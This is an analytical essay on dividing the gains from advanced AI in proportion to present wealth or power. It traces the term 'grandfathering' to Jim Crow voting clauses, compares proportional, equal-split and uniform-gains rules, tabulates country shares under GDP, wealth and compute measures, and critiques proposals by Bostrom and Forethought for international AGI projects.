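# Grandfathering Current Wealth and Power as the Baseline for Sharing AI Gains

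## What it means to divide gains by present holdings

If AI multiplies what the world can produce, governments, companies and people will have to settle who gets how much of the increase. Markets will settle part of this without anyone deciding, but Dennis and Manning warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that the benefits of advanced AI "may not be widely shared by default". One possible answer is to divide the gains in proportion to what everyone has now. A country with a quarter of today's world output would receive a quarter of whatever AI adds, and a person with a millionth of today's wealth would receive a millionth of the new wealth.

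Grandfathering gives parties shares of future AI gains in proportion to what they hold on a chosen date, called the reference date. A party can be a state, a company or a person. The gains are the extra output or resources that advanced AI makes available beyond what exists today. The rule appeals to people who want an agreement that today's powers could sign, and it troubles people who see that it gives the largest shares to those who already have the most. The rule is easy to confuse with the much weaker idea that AI should leave nobody poorer than they are now.

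### Where the word comes from

The word "grandfathering" comes from election law. After Reconstruction, the period of federal oversight of the South that followed the American Civil War, white Southern politicians set out to stop Black men from voting. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 barred them from openly using race to do this, so they used literacy and property tests, which many white men would also have failed.

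Louisiana's constitution of 1898 required men registering to vote to prove that they could read and write or that they owned property assessed at $300 or more. A further section, reprinted in BlackPast's *(1898) Louisiana Grandfather Clause* (2010), exempted any man who had been entitled to vote on or before January 1, 1867, along with his sons and grandsons. Hardly any Black man in Louisiana had a father or grandfather who qualified, because Congress waited until later in 1867 to pass the act that made the seceded states guarantee Black suffrage before they could rejoin the Union. Men claiming the exemption had to register by August 31, 1898, when the list closed permanently. The chair of the convention's judiciary committee, quoted by 64 Parishes, stated the delegates' purpose openly: "We met here to establish the supremacy of the white race."

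Several states passed such clauses from 1895 on, most of them temporary. According to GPO's *Fifteenth Amendment* (2017), a chapter of the official annotated US Constitution, the Supreme Court unanimously struck down Oklahoma's permanent version in *Guinn v. United States* in 1915. The ruling left literacy tests themselves legal. Du Bois's *The Grandfather Clause* (1915) had described the device as "establishing hereditary privilege in this republic". In 1916 Oklahoma passed a new statute that kept everyone who had voted in 1914 on the rolls and gave other qualified citizens a few weeks at most to register or lose the vote permanently. The white voters of 1914 owed their places on the rolls to the clause the Court had just struck down. The Court struck down the new statute too, in 1939.

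The phrase stayed in use after the laws were gone. The word history *grandfather clause* (2022) records it in a North Carolina newspaper in February 1899 and, by 1919, in an engineering magazine, which called for a "grandfather's clause" in any licensing bill so that engineers already in practice would not suffer. Grandfathering in this sense is an exemption that lets people who are already in stay in when the rules change.

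Grandfathering began as an exemption, but resource policy then used it to set the size of each user's share. A regulator that caps the total catch of a fishery or the total emissions of an industry has to distribute rights under the cap. It could auction them or divide them equally, but *Grandfathering with Anticipation* (Costello and Grainger, 2022) documents that regulators usually give them to existing users in proportion to past use. Its examples include sulphur dioxide permits, fishing quotas and groundwater. The review article *Grandfathering* (2019) uses the word more loosely, for any preference given to existing users over new entrants because of prior use. *What is grandfathering?* (Knight, 2012) defines it more narrowly, as letting an emitter claim the same percentage of total emissions as it emitted before.

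Knight calls grandfathering "strong" when only the past counts, and notes that real schemes rarely go that far. For example, the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, held most rich countries to 92% of their 1990 emissions but let Iceland rise to 110%. Applied to wealth instead of pollution, the strong version is the proportional rule, which divides gains solely in proportion to present holdings.

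### The formula and an example

Let party i hold x(i) on the reference date. Let X be the sum of everyone's holdings and G the gain. The proportional rule gives party i

G × x(i)/X

of the gain, so that party i ends with

x(i) + G × x(i)/X = x(i) × (1 + G/X).

The factor in the last bracket is the same for every party, so large and small holdings grow at the same rate and each party's share of the total does not change.

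Suppose A holds 80, B holds 20, and AI adds 900. Dividing the gain by present holdings multiplies each holding by 1 + 900/100, or 10. A receives 720 and ends with 800, while B receives 180 and ends with 200. The ratio between them is still 4 to 1, but the gap grows from 60 to 600. If they split the gain equally instead, each receives 450, so A ends with 530 and B with 470. The gap stays at 60 and the ratio falls to about 1.13 to 1.

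Moulin's *Fair Distribution*, a textbook chapter on division problems, presents these two rules alongside a third that he calls uniform gains. This rule gives everyone the same final amount, except that nobody may end with less than they started with. If the gain is 900, A and B end with 500 each and the exception doesn't apply. If the gain is only 40, the exception applies, so A stays at 80 and B receives the whole gain, rising to 60.

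| Rule, with a gain of 900 | A receives | B receives | Final holdings | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 720 | 180 | 800 and 200 | 4 to 1 | 600 |
| Equal split of the gain | 450 | 450 | 530 and 470 | 1.13 to 1 | 60 |
| Uniform gains | 420 | 480 | 500 and 500 | 1 to 1 | 0 |

Moulin's own case is a pianist who earned $50,000 a year alone and a violinist who earned $100,000, and who then make $210,000 together as a duo. The proportional rule pays them $70,000 and $140,000, an equal split of the surplus $80,000 and $130,000, and uniform gains $105,000 each. Which looks fair depends, for Moulin, on how one understands the collaboration. If the old salaries are a decent proxy for what each musician brings to the duo, the proportional answer makes sense. If their contributions are as hard to separate as two hands clapping, it doesn't. (Whether present wealth earns anyone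 a moral claim on the gains from AI is a separate argument, which the arithmetic cannot settle.)

The proportional rule leaves the ratio between A's and B's resources unchanged but makes the absolute gap ten times as wide. One way to defend judging the rule by ratios is to suppose that each doubling of resources is worth the same to a party however much it starts with. Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk on how AI-driven abundance could bring rivals' goals together, adopts roughly this assumption for illustration by treating utility as the logarithm of resources. A tenfold rise is then worth as much to A as to B, and the rule looks even-handed. But under the same assumption, the equal split produces more total welfare. Moving from the proportional rule to the equal split cuts A's growth from tenfold to about 6.6-fold and raises B's from tenfold to 23.5-fold, and on a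 logarithmic scale B's improvement is about twice A's loss.

The proportional rule does have one technical advantage when the parties are states. Moulin points out that, under this rule, creditors of a bankrupt firm can't change their combined share by merging or splitting claims. The same holds for gains. Suppose B breaks up into two states holding 10 each. Under the proportional rule they end with 100 each, or 200 together, as before. Under an equal split, three parties now receive 300 each, so B's successors end with 620 between them and A falls from 530 to 380. Anyone who proposes equal shares must therefore first say who counts as a party, since an equal share per state is very different from an equal share per person. The proportional rule avoids that dispute, but it requires agreement on what to measure and when, which is hard to reach.

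### Protecting holdings and scaling new claims

A party might ask not to lose what it has. In the example, this means A must not end below 80 and B must not end below 20. A party might also ask for new gains to be divided in proportion to existing holdings, which would give A four times as much of the 900 as B. People who talk about "respecting existing positions" often mean the first, weaker request but argue as though it implied the second.

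In his talk, Drexler says that strong AI could eliminate poverty "while preserving relative wealth", with billionaires still on top and the global poor still at the bottom, only vastly richer. This is the proportional rule, or close to it. But he says his argument for cooperation requires much less, only "some reasonable division of gains".

The modest request secures what economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. Any division of the whole 900 that leaves A with at least 80 and B with at least 20 qualifies. A can end with anywhere from 80 to 980, and B with the rest of the 1,000. All three rules in the table meet this condition, as does giving the entire gain to either party. The argument that sharing AI's gains should make nobody worse off therefore supports protecting each party's present holding, but it does not by itself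 support dividing the gains 4 to 1.

If present holdings are X and the gains are G, protecting present holdings settles who gets X out of a final total of X + G. If AI raises output by half, present holdings are two thirds of that total, and protecting them decides most of the outcome. If output grows tenfold they are a tenth, and if it grows a thousandfold, a thousandth. Drexler makes a related point with an example in which A seizes 90% of everything. Suppose the total starts at 100 and B holds 20. If the total grows by 50%, B's remaining 10% comes to 15, less than it had before. If the total grows tenfold, B's 10% comes to 100, five times its old holding. When growth is large and the most is at stake, protecting what people have takes only a small share of the total, and so leaves open who should get nearly all of it.

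Precedents from pollution permits need some care for the same reason. Regulators usually divide a total that is smaller than current use. Suppose A and B emit 80 and 20 tonnes and the cap is 50. They can't both keep emitting as much as before, and cutting each by half, to 40 and 10, is a natural way to acknowledge their prior use. Here it is hard to tell respecting prior use from scaling shares to it. The difference becomes clear when the total grows, because everyone can keep what they have and there is still 900 to divide.

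Cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how a group might divide what it produces jointly, formally distinguishes the two ideas. *A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles* (2025) treats equal surplus sharing and proportional sharing as distinct solutions and describes a generalisation, due to Funaki and Koriyama, in which either can use any chosen benchmark. Equal surplus sharing starts each party at its benchmark and adds the same amount to each, while proportional sharing uses the benchmarks as weights. Two governments could therefore agree on the exact baseline and still disagree about how to divide the gains.

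The distinction is less clear for holdings that carry a right to future income. An owner of shares in an AI company can fairly say that protecting the shares includes protecting the profits they earn, even if those profits grow a hundredfold. Existing property law assigns part of the gains this way. But it doesn't support the same claim from somebody whose 80 consists of farmland or office buildings that had nothing to do with the new wealth. The proportional rule would still pay that person at the same rate as the shareholder.

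Protection may also fall short of what a strong party wants. If A expects to capture 850 of the gain without any agreement on sharing, an assurance that it will never drop below 80 is worth nothing to it. A would judge any offer against this no-deal outcome, which can be far above its present holding.

### Income and control

More income can make every party richer, but the total amount of control over decisions is fixed. If a body decides by vote, the voting shares add up to 100% before and after AI, so G in the formula is zero. Applying the proportional rule to control therefore means keeping present shares, and one party's share can rise only if another's falls.

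Proportional votes also don't give proportional influence. Moulin notes that simple proportionality fails for voting weights because a small party "may end up with no influence whatsoever". If A has 80 votes and B has 20, A decides everything under majority rule. B's fifth of the votes gives it no influence, whereas a fifth of the income would keep its full value. A small party can also have more influence than its share of the votes. If three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 votes, any two make a majority, so the party with 2 has as much power to make or break a coalition as either of the others.

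A settlement can therefore divide income by one rule and control by another. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies building artificial general intelligence (AI able to do essentially all economically useful work that people can do) should be open to investors and governments from around the world. In his illustration, all shares participate in the profits but carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each depending on their class, so that "profit participation and voting rights can be partially separated". Suppose A owns 80 shares with one vote each and B owns 20 shares with ten votes each. If every share earns the same profit, A collects 80% of the total, but B outvotes A by 200 to 80.

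Such a separation may not last, since money can buy influence that doesn't show up in shareholdings. Drexler treats this as a harder problem than dividing resources. He says people object to others having a great deal of wealth and security because those "tend to be used at our expense". B might reasonably care about that even with ten times its old income.

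## Which measure of present position, and on what date

The proportional rule needs a number for each party. The 80 and 20 in the example of A and B were not tied to any particular measure. Governments could use national income (converted at either of two kinds of exchange rate), household wealth, computing power for AI, or the value of their AI companies. The United States would collect about 15% of the gains under one of these measures and about 75% under another.

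### What the candidate measures count

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year for final use. To compare countries, statisticians have to convert it into one currency. The simplest way is to use market exchange rates. These rates mostly reflect goods and investments that cross borders, so they understate output in countries where local services are cheap. For example, a haircut in Lagos costs a fraction of what a similar haircut costs in New York, so it adds much less to GDP measured this way. Conversion at purchasing power parity (PPP) corrects for this by valuing every country's output at a common set of prices, which makes most poor economies look larger.

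The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) weights countries' growth rates by GDP at purchasing power parity (PPP) but adds up their budgets and trade at market exchange rates. The Fund's formula for members' quotas blends the two. PPP is the better guide to how people live, and market rates to what a country can buy abroad, including AI chips.

Household wealth is what people own, such as homes, shares and savings, minus what they owe. It builds up over years, whereas GDP counts one year's output, so a wealth measure favours countries that have long been rich or have high asset prices. Wealth also depends on national habits. The Swiss bank UBS, in its *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026), attributes the number of millionaires in a country partly to home ownership, private retirement saving and tax incentives. A country whose citizens rely on state pensions looks poorer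 on this measure than one with private pension funds, even if its pensioners live just as well.

Measuring present position by AI compute, the capacity of the chips that train and run AI systems, favours countries that have bought chips and have the electricity to run them. Negotiators would still have to decide whether a data centre counts towards the country where it stands or the country of the company that owns it. Gulf states that host American-owned data centres would want to count by location, and the United States by ownership.

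An AI company's market value is the price investors put on it, and its revenue is what it receives from customers. Both measures depend on which firms count as AI companies. If only firms that build leading models count, the measures leave out ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures most of those chips. Including them would give Europe and Taiwan a much larger stake. Market value also already reflects investors' forecasts of future profits, so a rule based on it would give investors a share of AI gains because they had expected those gains.

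### Shares under each measure

The table gives percentages of the world total for 2025, except in the last column. The population and PPP figures come from the IMF, and the wealth figures come from UBS. The market-rate figures for individual countries come from World Report Now's *Economy rankings*, which republishes World Bank data. For compute, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), a study from the research group Epoch AI, puts about 75% of the performance in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China as of March 2025. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so these shares are rough.

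| | Population | GDP at PPP | GDP at market rates | Household wealth | AI supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.3 | 14.6 | 26.1 | 35.7 | 75 |
| China | 17.5 | 19.6 | 16.5 | 18.5 | 15 |
| Euro area | 4.5 | 11.4 | about 15 | 21.9 | under 10 |
| India | 18.2 | 8.2 | 3.4 | under 11.5 | under 10 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 14.9 | 3.6 | 1.7 | – | under 10 |
| Low-income developing countries | 20.0 | 4.5 | about 2 | – | under 10 |

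Several of these cells are approximations. The 21-country euro area stands in for the European Union, but the wealth figure covers all of Western Europe. Germany and France together have 5.1% of world GDP at PPP and 7.2% at market rates. Applying the same ratio to the euro area's PPP share gives it 16% at market rates, though the true figure is probably a little lower because prices are lower in the southern and eastern members. UBS groups mainland China with Hong Kong and Taiwan, and includes India in a region that holds 11.5% of world wealth.

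The World Bank's *Sub-Saharan Africa (IDA & IBRD countries)* gives the region's GDP as $1.98 trillion in 2024, which the table compares with a 2025 world total of $118 trillion. Wealth data for the region are scarce. South Africa is the only African country in UBS's sample of 56 markets, according to Nairametrics' *Top 20 richest countries by average wealth per adult in 2026* (2026). All other markets worldwide together hold less than 8% of global wealth. The last two rows overlap because 35 of the IMF's 58 low-income developing countries are in sub-Saharan Africa. The market-rate figure for the low-income group is based on Africa's ratio of market-rate to PPP figures. In the compute column, the remaining 10% is shared by all countries other than the United States and China.

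Suppose AI adds $100 trillion a year, a little less than the world's present output. Each percentage point of the gains is worth $1 trillion a year. Switching from PPP to market exchange rates gives the United States an extra $11.5 trillion. India loses $4.8 trillion, almost three fifths of what it would have received. Sub-Saharan Africa loses $1.9 trillion, a little over half, and China loses $3.1 trillion. Switching from market exchange rates to household wealth adds $9.6 trillion to the American share, and switching from wealth to compute adds another $39 trillion.

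China's share is between 15% and 20% on every measure, close to its share of the world's population, but its share relative to the United States varies much more. China would receive about a third more than the United States if the gains were divided by GDP at PPP, less than two thirds as much by GDP at market exchange rates, and a fifth as much by compute. The two governments could therefore agree to divide the gains "by GDP" and still disagree about which of them should receive more.

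Other blocs could also look for a measure that favors them. The euro area would do best with exports, where the IMF gives it 25.2% of the world total, against 9.9% for the United States. Its share is high partly because a car sent from Germany to France counts as an export, while one sent from Michigan to Ohio does not. The proportional rule is supposed to give parties the same combined share whether they merge or split, but it does so only if the merged party's total equals the sum of its parts. Exports don't meet this condition. If the euro area became one country, trade among its members would no longer count as exports, and its share would fall.

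The rule also preserves existing ratios only in the measure used to divide the gains. If AI doubled world output and governments divided the added dollar income in proportion to GDP at PPP, India would end with about 5.8% of the world's dollar income, up from 3.4%, and the United States with about 20%, down from 26%. An American negotiator could reasonably call that redistribution, and an Indian negotiator could reply that the dollar figures had always understated India's economy.

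### The gain per head

An equal split of the $100 trillion would give everyone on Earth about $12,200 a year. Splitting it in proportion to GDP at PPP would give the United States about $41,000 per resident and sub-Saharan Africa about $2,900, a ratio of 14 to 1. Low-income developing countries as a group would get about $2,700 per resident. At market exchange rates, the United States would get $74,000 and sub-Saharan Africa $1,400, a ratio of 53 to 1. The American figure rises to $101,000 if governments use household wealth instead of GDP, and to about $213,000 if they use compute. China's figure stays between roughly $10,500 and $13,700 under all of these measures.

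These averages assume that each state divides its share evenly among its people. If the parties are individuals and the rule follows personal wealth, payments vary far more. UBS estimates that 58 million adults have more than $1 million each and together own 48.4% of the wealth in its sample. They would each receive about $830,000 per year. The roughly 1.6 billion adults with less than $10,000 own 0.6% of the wealth and would each receive about $390. In the United States, the average adult has $696,000, but the median adult has $69,000. If the country's share were based on its average wealth and then divided according to personal wealth, the typical American would receive far less than the average payment.

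### A date in the past

Louisiana's grandfather clause excluded people mainly through its cut-off date of January 1, 1867. A reference date for AI gains would also affect who gets what, even if nobody chose it to exclude anyone.

A baseline set at a fixed date becomes outdated as shares of wealth change. UBS estimates that emerging markets, a group of 15 countries that includes China, India and Brazil, held 8.4% of global wealth in 2000 and 26.2% in 2025. A rule based on wealth in 2000 would give them $8.4 trillion of the $100 trillion, less than a third of what they would get based on their 2025 wealth. But they would prefer 2022 to 2025, because their share was then 28.8%. Each party would want the date when its own share peaked, and those dates differ.

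Measures of compute go out of date quickly. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. If the world's total compute grows at that pace, a country that stops building will see its share halve in nine months and fall to about a sixth of its original level in two years. A two-year-old reference date would therefore greatly overstate that country's position.

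UBS's chief economist attributes most year-to-year changes in relative wealth to exchange rates, which can move without much change in the real economy. In 2025 the euro rose almost 9% against the dollar, and Asia-Pacific's share of global wealth fell from almost 36% to 32.8%, though its wealth in dollars grew. Setting the reference date one year later would therefore cost the region about $3 trillion of every $100 trillion shared. Exchange rates also affect GDP at market rates. 财联社's *IMF：日本GDP明年或被印度和英国超越，降至全球第六* (2026), a Chinese news report on the IMF's October forecasts, gives Japan a 2026 GDP of $4.34 trillion, ahead of Britain's $4.27 trillion and India's $4.06 trillion. For 2027 the order reverses, with India at $4.52 trillion and Japan last of the three. The report mentions the weak yen among Japan's difficulties. These differences would matter to the three governments, though each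 economy is a small part of a world economy that Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) puts at just over $128 trillion.

A past date has the great advantage that nobody can go back and acquire more, but governments can still revise their figures for that date upward. When Nigeria updated its national accounts to cover the digital economy and more of its informal sector, its GDP for 2019 rose by 40.8%, according to the IMF. If that revision carried through to later years, it would be worth about 0.3% of world GDP at PPP, and a share of that size would be $300 billion a year out of $100 trillion. Nigeria had good reasons for the update, and the new figures are very likely better than the old ones. But a baseline that used GDP would give every government a strong motive to find unrecorded output. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) describes a milder case, in which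 six countries rose to a higher income group in July 2026, and revisions to national accounts and population counts explain some of the moves.

Negotiators could deal with this by naming an edition of the statistics as well as a year, but that would lock in the edition's errors and gaps. Cuba and North Korea do not belong to the IMF and have no entry. IMF staff estimated most of Venezuela's figures since 2018, and the Fund advises readers to treat those estimates with caution.

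### The scramble before a future date

An early baseline becomes outdated, which is a reason to choose a later date or one that moves. But if governments announce today that they will divide the gains according to holdings at the end of 2028, they will have two years to acquire more of whatever counts.

If a party holding x of a total X receives G × x/X of a gain G, one extra unit of holdings brings it roughly G × (X − x)/X² more. When the gain is 900, A holds 80 and B holds 20, an extra unit brings A about 1.8 and B about 7.2. If a unit costs 1, both have reason to buy more, even if the extra units are useless for anything else.

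If B doubles its holding to 40 and A does nothing, B's share rises from a fifth to a third and its gain from 180 to 300, while A's gain falls from 720 to 600. A's best reply is to buy until it holds about 150, which brings its share back to 79%. Together they have then spent about 90, and the division is almost the same as before.

The outcome is worse if B can borrow enough to continue. Both then keep buying until each holds 225, the point at which another unit brings in no more than it costs. Together they have spent 350, well over a third of the 900 gain, which they split equally. A ends up with 305 after its costs, compared with 720 if neither had bought more units. This assumes that A and B pay the same price per unit, which favors B. Still, A has reason to worry that announcing the date in advance could erase the lead that the rule was meant to preserve.

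For AI, the wasted money may matter less than the lost cooperation on reducing risk. *AI 2040*, a plan from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Its Space Governance Supplement (2026) considers how to divide the resources of space. It argues that parties who expect a division by bargaining power will jockey for position during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, instead of cooperating to reduce risk.

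A government that halts data-centre construction for six months to improve safety currently loses some business and time. If shares depended on compute at a future date, the halt would also reduce that government's share of all later AI gains, as would accepting a cap. Each government would know that its rivals were making the same calculation. They would also disagree about the date, since those ahead today would want an early one and those expecting to catch up would want a late one. While they argued, both groups would have reason to keep building, because more compute would help them whichever date they chose.

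This can start without anyone announcing a formula. In *The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce*, Davies, Francois and Polanco (2026) ask why governments subsidise research that could help their companies seize resources in space by force, when international law makes the governments liable for the damage. In their model, the threat of conflict affects the terms of a later treaty banning it, so a government that first strengthens its own firms can push for a better treaty. This theoretical model can't tell us how large the effect would be for AI, but it suggests that the supplement's worry applies to any settlement in which strength at signing affects the terms, including one that never mentions the proportional rule.

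### Which measures are easiest to inflate

The scramble is worst where parties can raise the number cheaply, or where raising it is dangerous in itself.

The value of AI companies is the easiest measure to inflate. A private company that sells 1% of its shares to a friendly investor for $10 billion gets a paper value of $1 trillion without anyone producing anything. The rule itself would also raise AI companies' share prices, because their shares would carry a claim on the world's AI gains. Revenue is only a little harder to inflate. Two companies that each buy $10 billion of services from the other both report $10 billion more in sales.

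Household wealth is too large for most governments to manipulate, but it follows the stock market. Financial assets make up 79% of gross household wealth in the United States and 26% in India, so a boom in AI shares just before the baseline date would raise the American share much more than the Indian one. GDP at market rates moves with the currency. A 10% appreciation immediately raises a country's measured GDP by 10% relative to everyone else's, and a central bank with large reserves can sometimes engineer one for a few months. GDP at PPP is much harder to shift through the exchange rate, so countries could raise it mainly through statistical revisions or actual growth. A race to grow would waste little, since people get to consume the extra output.

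Compute is harder to fake than a share price. Countries would be tempted to exaggerate their capacity rather than hide it, but inspectors can count chips, and chips cost money and need electricity. However, a party with money can improve its position by buying more chips, and those purchases bring forward the AI systems that the safety measures were supposed to slow down. A race to acquire compute could therefore do more harm than a race to raise company valuations, even though valuations are easier to manipulate.

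Averaging over several years helps with both manipulation and noise. The IMF already averages market-rate GDP over the preceding three years when it weights countries' interest rates and exchange rates. Under the same method, a spike in the final year would count for only a third. Averaging helps less against manipulation if governments know the averaging period before it begins.

GDP at PPP for a past year, taken from a single published edition, leaves countries the least room to scramble for a larger share. But of the table's four measures of economic or AI strength, it gives the United States its smallest share, 14.6%, so Washington would have more reason to reject it than the other three.

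## AI proposals that divide gains by wealth or strength

Plans for advanced AI rarely divide its gains by a published statistic, but they let current wealth and power affect the shares in other ways. Bostrom would allow anyone to buy shares in the companies that build AGI, so what people receive would depend on what they can afford. Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would give the United States 52% of a joint government project, largely to make the plan acceptable to the US government. The AI Futures Project imagines giving everyone an equal claim to the resources of space and then letting people sell those claims to whoever has money. None of these plans divides the gains strictly in proportion to wealth or power, and Forethought's formula reserves less for India than a division by GDP would.

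### Shares that anyone may buy

In Bostrom's model, open global investment, AI companies operate under the laws of a host country, most likely the United States. The host welcomes even rivals such as China as shareholders, perhaps capped at 20% for any one country, and promises not to nationalise the companies or single them out for punitive taxes. Bostrom expects powerful people who own shares to defend the companies' property rights, and he hopes that a rival government with a stake will be a little less eager to race. He also thinks the model resembles what already exists, so governments could adopt it without first negotiating a treaty.

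The model contains no formula for dividing gains, but share purchases can produce the same split as the proportional rule. Suppose A and B, again holding 80 and 20, each put a quarter of their wealth into AI shares, so that A invests 20 and B invests 5. If the shares rise to 37 times their purchase price, A gains 720 and B gains 180, which is how the proportional rule would divide 900.

The match depends on both investing the same fraction of their wealth. If B needs most of its 20 for food and rent and can spare only 2, it gains 72. Poor households can generally risk a smaller share of what they own than rich ones, and people without savings can't take part at all. Open investment will therefore probably favour existing wealth somewhat more than the proportional rule does.

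Bostrom answers the charge of unfairness by comparing Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. World wealth has a Gini of about 0.89. He guesses 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership, because financial assets are more concentrated than wealth as a whole. (The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded shares but only about 35% of all wealth.) He calculates a Gini of 0.96 for an AGI project owned by the American state.

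The 0.96 comes from ordering everyone in the world from the smallest stake to the largest and plotting their cumulative share of the total. The line stays at zero for the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States, then rises in a straight line to 100% over the remaining 4.2%. The area under it is half of 0.042, or 0.021. The Gini is one minus twice that area, or 0.958.

This calculation assumes that every American gets an equal stake, which Bostrom calls optimistic, and that nobody else gets anything. If the US government gave a tenth of the project's profits to the rest of the world in equal amounts per person, the Gini would fall to about 0.86, below his figure for shares. His comparison holds against a national project that keeps all its profits, but fairly modest foreign transfers would reverse it.

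The figure for shares rests on an assumption too, that people will own AGI companies in the same pattern as they own companies in general. Young technology companies usually belong to far fewer people. Suppose founders, employees and early investors, too few to register in the world's population, keep a fraction s of an AGI company, and the holdings of everyone else have a Gini of g. The combined Gini is

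1 − (1 − s)(1 − g).

If g is 0.91, the middle of Bostrom's range, and insiders keep 53% of the company, the result is 0.958, the same as for the national project. Open investment does better on this measure only if outsiders end up with about half of the company or more.

Outsiders also have to pay for their shares, and the Gini comparison doesn't account for the price. Suppose investors think an AI company has a 10% chance of becoming worth $50 trillion and will otherwise be worthless. Leaving interest and risk aside, they will value the company at $5 trillion. An outsider who buys 1% pays $50 billion for a 10% chance at $500 billion, and so breaks even on average. Offering shares to the world at that price lets outsiders take part in the bet, but the existing owners keep the $5 trillion of value that the market already expects. Outsiders gain on average only if investors have underrated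 AI, if outsiders earn a premium for bearing risk, or if the company sells to them at a discount.

Buying shares at a fair price can still be sensible. A translator who expects AI to replace her could insure herself by buying shares that pay most if it does. But this takes savings, and the people whose wages are most at risk from AI often have the least.

Profits may be a small part of the gains. If there are several AGI companies, Bostrom expects competition to eliminate a substantial part of the profit they could otherwise have made, and he counts this in the model's favour. Lower prices then spread the gains well beyond the shareholders, but customers benefit in proportion to how much they buy. A firm that spends $10 million a year on AI saves a thousand times as much from a price cut as one that spends $10,000.

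Bostrom argues that taxes make open investment fairer, since governments in many countries would tax dividends and spend the revenue on their citizens. But he acknowledges that tax on a company's profits goes mainly to the country where it is incorporated. Americans own 35.7% of the world's household wealth. If investors worldwide hold the shares in proportion to that wealth, and the United States taxes a quarter of the profits, Americans collect 35.7% of the remaining three quarters. With the tax included, the United States receives about 52% of the profits.

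Shareholders may get income without any say in how the company uses AGI. Under Bostrom's share classes, outside investors could own 99.9% of the company and still lose every vote to the holder of a single Class C share, which carries 1,000 votes. Bostrom would prefer to distribute both profits and votes widely. But he also suggests the company might allot Class C shares to founders and other key parties, and limit the classes with extra votes to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

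Large technology companies already separate ownership from control. Bostrom notes that small groups hold the controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta, although both are publicly traded. Even where every share carries one vote, people who invest through funds usually leave the voting to the fund manager. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies. A foreign government that buys shares in order to influence AGI would need to check what voting rights come with them. The host government could also forbid the company to release a product, whatever the shareholders decide.

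Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would have very little influence per person. He replies that an American government project or a privately held American company would probably leave them with even less, and that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares on behalf of those who can't afford any.

This is a fairly strong argument against nationalisation, at least if the US government would keep the proceeds. It is a weaker defence of dividing gains by purchasing power, because a plan can beat two very unequal alternatives without being the best that governments could agree on. Bostrom also considers a project run by the United Nations, which would include more people. He doubts it mainly because present power-holders and funders might not accept it, and because it would be slow to set up. Those doubts apply less to a project that gives the United States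 a majority and sets something aside for everyone else.

### An international project with fixed shares

Forethought proposes such a project and, by a different route, also arrives at 52% for the United States. It models the project on Intelsat, an international satellite consortium whose members voted roughly according to what they invested. Forethought's earlier paper, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, left membership, voting shares and benefit sharing to later work. Forethought supplied these in a 2026 note, along with a draft treaty, and warned that the specifics are almost certainly wrong. Members would stop training the most advanced AI systems outside the project, so that the project could slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it.

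| Who holds the equity | Share | What they give for it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Investment in proportion to equity |
| Eight other founding members, together | 15% | Investment in proportion to equity |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% | The purchase price |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | No payment, but they must follow the rules |

Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are founders because they already share intelligence with the United States, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because chip production depends on them. Forethought admits that this group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control over AGI, when the alternative is one country making all the decisions.

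Feasibility is also Forethought's reason for giving the United States 52% of the equity. Forethought reasons that the country dominates AI and would probably dominate even more without the project, so it has to receive enough to make joining attractive. But no measure of American strength yields 52%. The figure is twice the country's share of world GDP at market exchange rates, about three and a half times its share at PPP, and twelve times its share of population, and it is well below its share of AI supercomputing. Because votes follow equity, the United States could settle most questions alone with 52%, but not with 45%.

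In Forethought's design, a strong country gets a founding share only if its inclusion is politically acceptable to the other parties. China is second only to the United States in AI supercomputing, but it gets no founding share because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse. Forethought also leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to make China more likely to participate. Both could buy in later.

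Countries in good standing divide half of their 10% equally per country and the other half by population. If about 195 countries qualify, each receives roughly 0.026% of the project from the equal half. India, with 18.2% of the world's people, receives another 0.91% from the population half, or about 0.94% in total. Dividing by GDP would give India 3.4% or 8.2%, depending on the exchange rates used. To reach 3.4%, India would have to buy more than a tenth of the equity on sale.

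Small countries do better. The 58 low-income developing countries would together receive about 2.5%, a little above their share of world GDP at market exchange rates, because each collects an equal portion. A state with 100,000 inhabitants would hold more equity per resident than the United States, and about 400 times as much as India. As in the equal split between A and B, a country would gain by breaking up into smaller ones.

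An outsider judging the United States' 52% share should also count what the founders pay for their equity. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Suppose the project raises that sum by selling the unreserved 90% of its equity at a single price. The United States then pays about $578 billion, which it loses if the project fails. If the project earns $10 trillion, the United States collects $5.2 trillion, a net gain of about $13,000 per resident. India pays nothing and collects $94 billion, or about $63 per resident.

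Part of the American share is therefore an ordinary return on money at risk. The United States can buy so much at the founding price because of its strength. Later buyers acquire the 23% in stages, as the project needs money for more training runs. If the project's value has quadrupled by then, a billion dollars buys only a quarter of the equity it bought at the founding. India would face the same difficulty as a newcomer to Bostrom's AGI company, who pays existing owners for success that everyone already expects.

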